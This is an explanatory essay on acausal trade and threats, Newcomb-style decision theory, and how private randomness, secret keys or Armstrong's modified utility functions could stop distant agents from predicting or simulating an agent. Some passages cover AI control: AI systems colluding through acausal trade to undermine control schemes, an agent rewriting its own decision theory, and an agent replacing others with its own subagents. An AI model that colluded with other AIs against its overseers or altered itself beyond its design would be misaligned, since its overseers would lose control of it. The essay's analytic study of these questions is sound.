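# Private Randomness and Secret Keys as a Defence Against Simulation by Acausal Partners

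## What must a distant agent know about you to trade with you or threaten you?

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no causal contact, in which each benefits the other because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. The agents might live too far apart for light ever to pass between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. Nobody enforces the bargain, and neither agent ever sees whether the other kept its side. The idea grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than two who cooperate. Some decision theorists think that players who can predict each other well enough can cooperate without communicating. If they are right, a distant agent may be able to make threats as well as offers, and an agent who would rather not deal with such strangers has a reason to become hard to predict, for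 example by tossing a coin that nobody else can see or consulting a secret number. Whether that would help depends on what the distant agent needs to know.

### A trade without contact

Suppose Alice and Bob can never communicate. Each can do the other a favour that takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver. Each gains 2 if both do the favour and 0 if neither does. If only Alice does it, she loses 1 and Bob gains 3. Whatever Bob does, Alice is 1 unit better off refusing, and the same is true for Bob, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

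Suppose Bob does Alice a favour only if he predicts that she will do him one, and his prediction is right with probability p whichever way she chooses. Alice can expect 3p − 1 if she does the favour and 3(1 − p) if she refuses, since she then gains only when Bob wrongly predicts that she will do it. Doing the favour is better for her when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9, she can expect 1.7 from doing it and 0.3 from refusing. More generally, if Alice gains b from Bob's favour and loses c by doing hers, the condition is b(2p − 1) > c. If Bob does no better than guessing, p is 1/2 and Alice has no reason to do anything for him. Alice must also know enough about Bob to be confident that he deals on these terms.

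She may also be unsure that Bob exists. If she gives his existence probability q, the condition becomes qb(2p − 1) > c. With the numbers above and p = 0.9, the favour benefits her in expectation only if she thinks the probability that Bob exists is above about 42%.

This arithmetic assumes that Alice can treat her choice as evidence about what Bob does, although she cannot affect him. Philosophers debating Newcomb's problem disagree about whether a rational agent may reason this way.

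### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only on a forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

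| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Robert Nozick, who first published the problem in 1969, restated its two opposing arguments in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). One is that the million is either in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gains $1,000 either way. The other is that people who take both almost always find the opaque box empty. Nozick's predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone who relies on a random event, which matters when the chooser can randomise. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine about the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Many of the one-boxers had calculated that a predictor who is right just 50.05% of the time would be accurate enough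 to justify their choice. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, with 39.0% choosing both and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Its adherents take both boxes, since nothing they do now can change what the predictor did earlier. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take one box and $11,000 given that you take both, so the evidential decision theorist takes one.

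*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a newer theory, in which the agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best result. The predictor works from a model of that procedure, so the forecast and the choice match, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The functional decision theorist therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, the idea behind the theory is that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent, and one-boxers fare better. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem just rewards irrational people.

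Evidential and functional decision theory differ on how to treat correlations that do not arise from a model of the agent. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer, but a functional decision theorist smokes because the lesion contains no representation of anyone's reasoning. For a functional decision theorist, it therefore matters whether a distant partner has modelled how she decides or merely belongs to a population whose behaviour correlates with hers.

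A causal decision theorist in Alice's place refuses the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to psychological twins in separate rooms: cooperating is a good sign that the twin will cooperate too, but doesn't cause it to. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that nobody else should cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such cases, since the favour would not be returned. Many decision theorists therefore reject acausal trade, and the survey suggests that this is not a fringe position. If they are right, an agent can ignore acausal offers and needs no secret key to protect itself from them. Causal decision theorists may still grant that, before the predictor comes along, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. This matters here because an agent who equips itself with a secret source of randomness is also choosing in advance how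 it will decide.

### Threats

An acausal threat is a threat by an agent that has no causal contact with its target. It works only if the target infers the threat and the threatener predicts the target's response. The notorious example is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article, reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob, who lives after Alice, is programmed to do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows his source code exactly, so she knows what he will do before he exists, and she seems forced to pay because of that knowledge alone.

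For the threat to work, Alice must be sure that Bob will exist, and know him well enough to be confident that he would carry out the punishment. Punishing her would use up resources without changing what she did, so Bob would much rather she believed the threat and he didn't have to carry it out. If he is a causal decision theorist, he won't punish her, and Alice can see that in his code. He has a motive only if he thinks his decision is correlated with hers through her mental model of him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, doubted that anyone on Earth knew enough to put themselves in Alice's position, even on purpose, and most of the forum's users rejected Roko's argument.

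Trade requires the same mutual knowledge, but two agents who hope to cooperate want to understand each other and to be easy to understand. A potential blackmail victim has no reason to study the blackmailer that closely, because doing so could make the victim worth blackmailing.

### Prediction, shared reasoning and copies

A distant partner can matter to an agent because it predicts the agent, reasons as the agent does, or runs copies of the agent. Secrecy may affect each case differently, and each gets its own test below.

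A partner can predict what the agent will do and act on the forecast, as in Newcomb's problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) focuses on AI agents because source code determines their behaviour, so others can sometimes predict it reliably, though doing so takes resources. The partner might run the agent's program, or reason about it without running it, for instance by proving a theorem about it. The partner may learn the action itself or only the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. For example, Bob may know that Alice does the favour nine times in ten without knowing whether she will do it today.

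Agents who reason the same way don't need a forecast of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe twins who play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, knowing that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the twins' reasoning leads one of them to cooperate, the other will cooperate too. Their choices are logically correlated, meaning that they match because the same reasoning produces both, though neither choice affects the other.

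Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends cooperation through correlated decisions to strangers. If the universe or multiverse is large, it contains other civilisations, and some of their inhabitants make decisions much as we do. Taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. The partners need to believe that they will probably reach the same decision, but they do not need to know each other's location or source code.

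If Bob makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation of Alice, anyone in Alice's position has to consider whether she is Alice or the simulation. This self-locating uncertainty can lead even a causal decision theorist to do Bob a favour. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she is the simulation, and in either case cares only about what the real Alice ends up with. If she is simulated, doing the favour causes Bob to do one in return, which is worth 3 to the real Alice. If she is real, doing the favour leaves her 1 worse off. Her expected gain is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and it stays positive as long as she puts the chance of being simulated above 1/4.

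A simulated Alice who cares only about herself has no such stake in the trade, though a threatener could give her one by mistreating the simulation. So rejecting acausal influence rules out the other two routes but not this one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) investigates AI agents that deliberately make each other doubt whether they are in a simulation, in the hope of cooperation. Before two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, they watch a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated pair may have watched a further simulation before choosing, and so on.

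### What the partner never learns

Bob can use any of these routes without having heard of Alice. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade: being unusual*, points out that causally disconnected agents have no information about any particular agent elsewhere. They may have statistics on starting conditions across the universe and how often life evolves, and perhaps results from simulations, which let them estimate what kinds of agent exist. But they never learn that Alice in particular exists, and she can't tell them, even if they would trade more with her if they knew.

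Armstrong illustrates the consequences for rare agents by imagining humans who all want the same thing and will give one person among them the power to decide for everybody. They happen to choose someone whose decision theory is unrelated to everyone else's. Distant agents don't know this and deal with humanity according to how they expect humans to decide, so the ruler can refuse every acausal bargain without changing how distant agents treat anyone. Unusual agents gain less from acausal trade and are under less pressure to take part in it.

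The loophole closes if people plan to use it, because a community that set out to appoint a ruler of this sort would make the appointment no longer unlikely, and distant agents could allow for it. Armstrong adds that matters might be different for an agent who may be inside a simulation, although he thinks that simulating unusual agents is not very informative. If agents of Alice's type are either almost non-existent or fairly common, her existence is evidence that they are fairly common. Only agents of that type can make this inference, so she would trade mostly with them.

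### Coins, keys and what they might achieve

An agent who wants to be unpredictable can use private randomness, meaning random bits that are statistically independent of everything its partner can compute or observe. It can also use a secret key, a string that it draws at random once, never discloses, and bases its later choices on. With fresh random bits, the agent may act differently each time the same situation recurs, whereas with a key it acts the same way each time, but nobody without the key can work out how.

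Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the partner is. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. A uniformly random n-bit key has n bits of entropy, and the chance of guessing it in one try is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3 in 10³⁹ for 128 bits. But a long key doesn't necessarily make Alice's choice hard to predict. If the key only decides whether she does the favour or refuses, her choice has at most 1 bit of entropy, and Bob can guess it correctly at least half the time.

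Alice can defend herself by letting a secret of this kind decide whether she does the favour or gives in to the threat. Even with her source code and unlimited computing power, Bob lacks the secret bits. If she gives both options an even chance, his forecasts are right half the time, the term 2p − 1 in the condition for trade falls to zero, and her action carries no information about his. A threatener who cannot tell whether she gave in cannot make the punishment depend on it. Alice might also hope that having the key shows that she is real, reasoning that nobody can run a faithful copy of her without it.

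Bob may not need Alice's random bits. He can know that she tosses a coin, and at what odds, and set his terms accordingly. He can also predict her decision to use a coin, or reach it himself if he reasons as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that when an agent is nondeterministic, the dependence between its choice and the prediction is "weakened, but not eliminated". A simulator could also give each copy of Alice an invented key, and the copy might be unable to tell it from the real one. If Armstrong is right, a disconnected partner works only from statistics about agents like Alice, so it could not learn her key and would not rely on doing so. It needs an estimate of how often such agents do the favour. If secret keys are a sensible precaution, many agents will adopt them, and a partner with good statistics will expect that.

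## How could secret or random information be built into an agent?

Alice's designers can make her draw random bits whenever she chooses, or give her one secret key from which she computes all her choices. They can also leave her choices predictable and put the randomness into her goals, so that she doesn't count an outcome as a gain if it would have happened without her. Each design assumes something different about what Bob can't find out.

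### Fresh bits at every decision

Alice needs a policy that assigns probabilities to her actions and a device that supplies random bits. Suppose her policy is to do Bob the favour with probability 0.3. Each time she has to choose, she reads 32 new bits from the device, treats them as a fraction between 0 and 1, and does the favour if the fraction is below 0.3.

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) describes a strategy of this kind as a function from the roll of a die to an action, where the roll can be any number between 0 and 1. In the simplest game, Ada and an opponent called the Devil each say heads or tails at the same time, and Ada wins if they match. The Devil knows her strategy but can't see her die. If she always said heads, he would always say tails. If she lets the die choose with equal odds, she wins half the time whatever he does. A die that the Devil could read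 would be useless to her, because there must be some roll on which she does at least as well as her average, and she could always act as if the die had shown that number.

Players who must act alike do worse with separate dice than with a shared one. Suppose Ada has two teammates, and all three must match each other and the Devil. They win 1 time in 8 if each has a separate die, and 1 time in 2 if all three can read the same die. If each pair shares a die, their best possible chance of winning is about 0.278. An agent that runs on several machines has the same problem, so its machines should share their random bits with each other and with nobody else.

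### One key for all choices

A key solves the coordination problem without any messages between the machines. Alice's designers draw the key k and store it on every machine she runs on. Whenever she meets a situation x, she computes her action a:

a = policy(x, F_k(x))

- x is a description of the situation, including anything that bears on the choice, such as what she believes about Bob.
- k is the secret key.
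- F is a pseudorandom function, a public recipe that turns a key and an input into a string of bits.
- F_k(x) is the string that the recipe produces from her key and this situation. Without the key, no practical test can tell the strings for different situations from coin tosses.
- policy is the rule that turns the situation and the string into an action.

To do the favour with probability 0.3, Alice reads F_k(x) as a fraction and compares it with 0.3, just as she would with fresh bits. If Bob knows everything in the formula except k, he can work out that she does the favour under about 30% of the possible keys, but not whether hers is one of them. The designers have to keep the key out of her source code, since otherwise a partner who knew the code would know the key too.

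With k fixed, Alice's action depends only on x, so all the machines that hold her key act alike in the same situation. If she wants to vary her behaviour, she can include the date or a running count in x.

### A chance event in the agent's goals

In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong (2015) changes what the agent wants rather than altering its choices directly. Some of his ideas for controlling AI systems relied on the systems being antagonistic to each other, which acausal trade between them could undermine.

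His example has two agents, Clippy and Stapley, who have no causal contact. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either 10 of the items the other values or 1 of the items it values itself. They reason identically, so each concludes that they will both do the same thing. Both cooperate, and each gets 10 instead of 1.

Armstrong then supposes that a chance event X switches Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, so it hardly affects the calculation so far, but if it doesn't happen, Clippy never runs. He replaces Clippy's utility p with

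p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where ¬X means that X did not happen and E(p | ¬X) is the number of paperclips to expect in that case. Stapley has no way of observing X. If Stapley cooperates, it makes 10 paperclips whether or not Clippy is running, so Clippy's reward for cooperating is about 10 − 10 = 0. If Clippy defects, it makes 1 paperclip that would not have existed without it, so its reward is 1 − 0 = 1. Clippy therefore defects. Stapley's designers can use a separate event Y in the same way, and then Stapley defects too.

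The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. Let D(π) be the value that Alice brings about directly by following a policy π, and A(π) the value that distant agents contribute because they predict that she would follow it. If X happens, the total is D(π) + A(π). If X doesn't happen, D drops out but A(π) remains, because the distant agents respond to what she would do if she were running and can't tell that she isn't. Her reward is the difference:

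[D(π) + A(π)] − A(π) = D(π)

Take the favours from the first section, which take 1 unit from the giver and are worth 3 to the receiver, and suppose that Bob predicts Alice perfectly:

| Alice's policy | Value if X happens | Value if X does not happen | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the favour | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice refuses. The same subtraction also gives her reason to refuse threats. If Bob would harm her unless she complied, he would do so whether or not X had happened, so the harm cancels out of her reward and complying only makes her worse off. Alice can still gain from trading with neighbours. If a neighbour can see her and returns her favours only when she is there to do them, the neighbour contributes 3 if X happens and nothing otherwise, so her reward is 2.

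Bob can know Alice's program and goals, and correctly predict that she will refuse him. The design requires only that he not know whether X happened. X can have very little entropy, about 0.011 bits if its probability is 0.999. The design still works if Bob correctly guesses that X happened, as long as he would have made the same offer if it hadn't.

One reader of *Acausal trade barriers* objected that Armstrong had merely changed the payoffs until the agents preferred to defect. Armstrong replied that the formula removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade while preserving what it gains through its own actions. The designer doesn't need to know what the trades are. Another reader worried that an agent credited only for its own impact might replace other useful agents with its own subagents to claim credit for their work.

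An agent that follows causal decision theory already ignores acausal offers, but Armstrong argues in *Acausal trade* that such an agent would not stay as its designers made it. If it could rewrite itself, it would become an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor makes the forecast after the rewrite. His altered utility function could instead be added to a decision theory that doesn't have this problem.

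The design fails if the partner can find out whether X happened. In Roko's basilisk, Bob lives after Alice and might look up whether anyone switched her on. His rewards and punishments could then depend on X, and the subtraction would no longer cancel them.

### Armstrong's objection and his repair

Armstrong later raised a further problem. If Bob simulates Alice, the event X happens inside the simulation, where Bob can see it. Because the simulated Alice is running, Bob can reward or punish her, and what he does counts in full towards her utility. They are causally connected, so this would be ordinary trade if she knew she was simulated. But if Alice can't tell whether she is simulated, she may do what Bob wants in case she is, and the real Alice then ends up trading acausally.

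Armstrong saw no repair without a drawback, because any repair has to make the agent behave as though it were not in a simulation, which is a mistake if it is in one. One option is to let Alice's utility count only what happens in a universe that follows the known laws of physics, will last for trillions of years and has the right limits on how fast information travels. Armstrong reasoned that a simulation that detailed would be indistinguishable from the real world and that its inhabitants would matter morally as much as anyone. But this Alice would ignore every apparent miracle, attributing even a voice from all the electrons in the universe at once to an unlikely quantum fluke.

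He therefore suggested a milder version, in which the designers multiply Alice's utility in each world w by a number r(w) that measures how realistic the world is. This weight is close to 1 for very plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. In the first section's example, Alice thought she was equally likely to be real or simulated, and she expected to gain 1 from doing the favour. If simulated worlds have a weight of 0.1, the 3 units at stake in the simulation count for only 0.3, so she expects 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35 and refuses. She would refuse at any weight below 1/3.

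If Alice can't alter r(w), the weights are equivalent to changing her prior probability for each kind of world. The realistic worlds together must start out far more probable than the simulated ones, and everyday events shouldn't shift the ratio much. With enough evidence that she was in a simulation, she could still act sensibly there. Armstrong also recommended capping utility, so that a simulator couldn't outweigh a small r(w) by promising an enormous reward. The repair depends on the designers' judgement of what a realistic world looks like, and a simulator who matched that description would defeat it.

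### Who can predict the bits?

Brice and colleagues quote the cryptographer Oded Goldreich's remark that randomness is "subjective to the observer". The same bits may be random to Bob and predictable to Alice's engineer, so a source is good enough for Alice if the partner she is worried about can't reproduce its output.

A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three bits. At each step the bits move one place to the right and the last one drops off. The new first bit is 0 if the old first and last bits were equal and 1 if they differed. Starting from 101, the bits become 010, 001, 100, 110, 111, 011 and then 101 again. If the bits that drop off are the output, anyone who knows the rule and sees three of them in a row can work out all the rest.

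Cryptographers design generators that are much harder to reverse, such as Blum Blum Shub, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Without the seed, nobody with realistic computing power can predict the next bit better than by guessing, but anyone who has the seed can recompute every bit. Every generator with finite memory eventually repeats itself. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) applies this to AI agents, modelling each one as a machine whose sequence of actions eventually becomes periodic. The repetition is no practical danger to Alice, since a well-designed generator with 128 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹²⁸ steps before it repeats.

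A poor choice of seed is more dangerous, because if Alice computed hers from the text of her own program or took it from the digits of π, Bob could compute it too. Readers debated a similar idea in the comments on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that discusses Newcomb's problem. One suggested choosing boxes according to a mathematical fact he didn't yet know, such as a digit in the exponent of the fiftieth Mersenne prime. Another replied that this wouldn't make him especially hard to predict. If he can compute the digit before choosing, so can the predictor, and if he chooses without computing it, the predictor can copy whatever method he uses instead. Other readers preferred to toss a coin or look at light from outside the solar system just before choosing, which would force the predictor to simulate more of the universe.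 Starlight would work as well as a coin for Alice, since Bob has no record of her sky.

She could also measure electronic noise, which comes from the thermal motion of charges in a component such as a resistor. Galvão and colleagues call this apparent randomness. In classical physics, someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could calculate the noise in advance. In quantum mechanics, even complete knowledge of a system's state gives only probabilities for most measurements. Galvão and colleagues prefer quantum sources where security matters, because an adversary might find a better way to predict classical noise.

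Thermal noise from Alice's resistor is already random to Bob, because he does not know the resistor exists. A quantum source would help against a partner who computed her whole world forward from its beginning. That partner would reproduce her noise and her key if her world were classical, but if it were quantum, he would obtain every possible outcome with its probability and could not tell which was hers.

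### Searching for the key from far away

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) measured a sustained speed of 0.897 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on Frontier, the world's most powerful supercomputer at the time. If testing a key took a single operation, Frontier would need about 12 trillion years to try them all, about 870 times the age of the universe. At the same speed, it would test every 32-bit key in about five billionths of a second. Bob would need much longer per key, because he has to simulate Alice's decision to find out what a key makes her do.

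These figures matter for an ordinary codebreaker, who can test each key on an intercepted message and stop when the text makes sense. Bob has no message from Alice and no record of her earlier choices, so he couldn't recognise the right key even if he had unlimited computing power and tried them all. He would only find that she does the favour under some keys and refuses under others. He could guess, or he could run her decision under a modest sample of keys to get a good estimate of how often she does the favour.

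Distance therefore protects Alice's key, because Bob can't break into her storage or bribe the engineer who installed it. For any single choice, a mediocre generator with a truly random seed would protect her from Bob about as well as an excellent one, because the attacks that expose mediocre generators start from their output, which Bob can't see.

This protection can fail when Alice and Bob share some history. Suppose Bob lives in another branch of a quantum multiverse, and Alice's designers generated her key before the branches split. Bob's branch then contains a copy of the key, and he may be able to read it even though the branches can no longer communicate. To keep her key secret from him, Alice would need bits from a quantum measurement made after the split.

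If Bob lives in the agent's future, he may find records of what she did. Suppose she used a 128-bit key to make 140 recorded choices, each with even odds. A wrong key matches all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁴⁰, so the chance that at least one wrong key does is about 1 in 4,000. If Bob has enough computing power to search the keys, he can probably identify hers and work out how she would have acted in situations that never arose. If she had used fresh random bits instead, he could learn her odds from her past choices, but not how the next toss would have turned out.

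### Ordinary software does not pick up quantum noise

Running on hardware made of quantum particles does little to make Alice unpredictable, because engineers build digital hardware to suppress quantum noise. A circuit treats every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in another as 1, so small fluctuations leave the bits unchanged. If noise did change the result of a calculation, we would call it a malfunction.

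A program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will almost always make the same choice in every branch of a quantum multiverse where the hardware works. If Alice's designers want her choice to vary between branches, they have to connect a device that amplifies a quantum event into a readable bit, such as a detector that registers which way a photon leaves a half-silvered mirror, and her program has to use that bit when it chooses. A program that uses a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed makes the same choices in every branch, however random they look.

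### Could anyone copy a mind exactly?

Quantum mechanics limits copying as well as prediction. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A device that turned |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩ would turn the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2, because quantum evolution is linear. That is an entangled pair, whereas two independent copies would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2.

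Aaronson has used the theorem to ask whether a machine could ever predict a person perfectly. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes his test, in which someone questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain and tries to tell them apart. Building the model requires a scan of the brain, and no scan can capture the brain's quantum state perfectly. How much this matters depends on how strongly quantum effects influence the brain. If the mind is mostly classical, the computer could still predict most of the person's decisions.

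*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) examined what would have to be true for perfect copying of a brain to be impossible. Aaronson argued that chaotic processes in the brain would have to amplify tiny events, which he called freebits, to which nobody could assign even a probability. Freebits would have to reside in quantum states, because a machine could otherwise copy them without disturbing the brain. Our ignorance of them would also have to stem from ignorance of the exact state of the early universe, since otherwise someone could monitor where they came from. Aaronson admitted that this was "a tall order".

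Freebits would hide more from Bob than a coin toss does, because he can know a coin's odds. But Alice's designers can't install them, and if she is ordinary software, her program and key are classical bits that anyone with access can copy exactly. The designers could instead let her carry unmeasured quantum states and measure one whenever she has to choose. Nobody could then copy the outcomes in advance, though a simulator who knew how the states were prepared could prepare others the same way and get outcomes with the same odds. This protection against copying makes little difference if Bob is disconnected from Alice, since he has nothing of hers to copy.

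### Certified randomness

Alice may not be able to trust her device. Aaronson (2014) points out in *Randomness Rules in Quantum Mechanics* that a commercial quantum generator might be badly calibrated, or somebody might have rigged it to produce a fixed pseudorandom sequence. Statistical tests can't rule out rigging, because a good pseudorandom sequence passes them too.

One way to check that a device's outputs weren't fixed in advance is a game for two devices that can't communicate. A referee sends each device a random bit, and each replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. Devices whose replies are fixed in advance for each question can win at most 75% of the time, while devices that share entangled particles can win about 85%. If the devices win clearly more than 75% of many rounds, their replies did not all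 come from a prepared list. This assumes that nothing travelled between the devices faster than light and that the referee's bits were random. Because the method needs random bits to start, it expands a short random seed into a longer random string.

The experiment by Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues needs only one quantum computer, which someone untrustworthy may control. A client used a 32-bit seed to generate quantum circuits and sent them over the internet to a trapped-ion machine with 56 qubits. The machine ran each circuit and returned a string of measurement results, taking 2.154 seconds on average. The Frontier supercomputer would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit, so a cheat with a conventional computer would have been too slow. The client collected 30,010 strings and later used supercomputers to check 1,522 of them against the results the circuits ought to produce.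 On a scale where an ideal quantum computer scores about 1 and unrelated strings score about 0, the machine scored 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.3.

The result certified 71,313 bits of entropy, assuming that a cheat had at most four times Frontier's computing power and, for each circuit, either ran it honestly or simulated it by known methods. If the cheat had six times Frontier's power, the certified amount would fall to roughly zero at the same level of confidence.

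The follow-up by Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, relied even more on timing. The client had a 98-qubit machine prepare a quantum state and waited until the last moment to reveal which measurement to make. The answer came back after 30 milliseconds on average. Light can travel 4,500 km and back in that time, so nobody farther away could have faked it. The computational assumptions have to hold only while the experiment is running, so a cheat gains nothing by getting a faster computer afterwards. Pseudorandom bits lack this protection, because someone may eventually find the seed.

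All these guarantees assume that Alice's clocks and distances are what they seem. If Bob is simulating her entire world, he can pause it while he calculates a convincing answer to the circuit challenge, and her clock will still show that only two seconds have passed. In the game with two devices, he runs both on the same computer and can let each reply depend on both questions. He can also read the seed. A simulated Alice could therefore receive the same perfect certificate for bits Bob chose as the real Alice would receive for truly random bits.

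Certification can still protect the real Alice from a careless or dishonest manufacturer. If every device from one factory contained the same hidden seed, a partner who had studied many agents like her might know the seed without having heard of her.

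## Does an unpredictable choice beat a predictor in the classic thought experiments?

The value of a coin toss to Alice depends on what a predictor does when it expects her to toss a coin, even if no predictor can foresee how the coin will land. Decision theorists have debated this in several thought experiments. In one, a coin raises her chance of survival from almost zero to a half, and in another it can cost her nearly a million dollars.

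### Newcomb's problem with dice

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only if it expects Alice to leave behind the $1,000 in the other box. *Cheating Omega*, an online post, proposes a way to get the million and, on average, part of the $1,000. Alice tosses two quantum coins, takes both boxes if both land tails, and otherwise takes only the opaque one. The predictor can't know how the coins will land, but it knows she has a 75% chance of taking one box, so its best forecast is that she will, and it fills the opaque box. She gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 the rest of the time, an average of $1,000,250.

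If Alice takes one box with probability r, and r is above 1/2, she can expect

$1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000

The expected payoff rises towards $1,000,500 as r falls towards 1/2. The argument works even if the predictor foresees every branch of a quantum multiverse, because it has to fill the box or leave it empty before the branches split.

Alice keeps her advantage even if the predictor is unreliable. If it reverses 1% of its forecasts, she can expect $990,000 from taking one box and $990,250 from tossing the two coins. *Cheating Omega* concludes that Newcomb's problem loses its special character once the chooser has quantum dice, since she can use them to earn up to $500 more than by one-boxing, however good the predictor is. The post also gives $500 as the advantage of two-boxing against a predictor that only guesses. That figure should be $1,000, because a guesser fills the box half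 the time whatever Alice does, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Against a good predictor, a dice player gets the million only because she is more likely than not to take one box, and the dice add at most 0.05% to what an ordinary one-boxer gets.

Randomizing also exposes Alice to a new risk. If she sets r, her probability of one-boxing, at 0.501, the predictor has to judge her odds very precisely to see that she is more likely to one-box. A 1 in 2,000 chance that it wrongly leaves the box empty would cost her about $500 on average, which cancels the gain from randomizing.

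Nozick had already ruled out this strategy in a note to his original paper, as a commenter on *Cheating Omega* pointed out. His predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Under this rule, Alice gets $1,000 one time in four by tossing her two coins and nothing otherwise, an average of $250. She would do better to take both boxes without randomising, and far better to take only one.

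A milder rule also removes any reason to randomise. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability q, where q is Alice's chance of taking one box. If the filling and her coin are independent, she can expect

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $999,000q

The best she can do is set q = 1. Every percentage point by which she lowers q loses her $9,990.

| Alice's chance of taking one box | Predictor fills the box if one-boxing is likelier | Predictor fills it with the same probability | Predictor leaves it empty for randomisers |
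|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 | $250 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor can follow the milder rule without calculating Alice's odds. It simulates her once, gives the simulation its own random bits, and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. If it instead runs three simulations and goes with the majority, Alice can again profit from randomising, but her best policy, taking both boxes about 1 time in 6,000, gains her only about 8 cents. As the number of simulations grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match her likelier choice, and her possible gain approaches $500.

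### Death in Damascus

A coin is much more useful to Alice when the predictor is trying to catch her. In Death in Damascus, a case that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, she meets Death and learns that he has an appointment with her the next day. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and written down that city as the meeting place. If they meet, she dies. His predictions are almost always right, so she will almost certainly die if she picks a city herself. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin and he can't foresee how it lands, she has a 50% chance of surviving.

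If Alice goes to Aleppo with probability p and Death knows p, his best option is to wait in the likelier city, so she survives with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A fair coin raises this to its maximum of 1/2, and knowing the odds then doesn't help Death. Alice wants Death's forecast to be wrong, whereas in Newcomb's problem she wants the predictor to be confident that she will take one box. Death also can't punish her for using a coin, because he can only choose between two cities.

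In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed turned the story into an argument against causal decision theory, in a paper called *Dicing with Death*. A merchant offers Alice the coin for a small fee. Death can predict whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends causal decision theory, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, the fee is Δ, and heads sends Alice to Aleppo:

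| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

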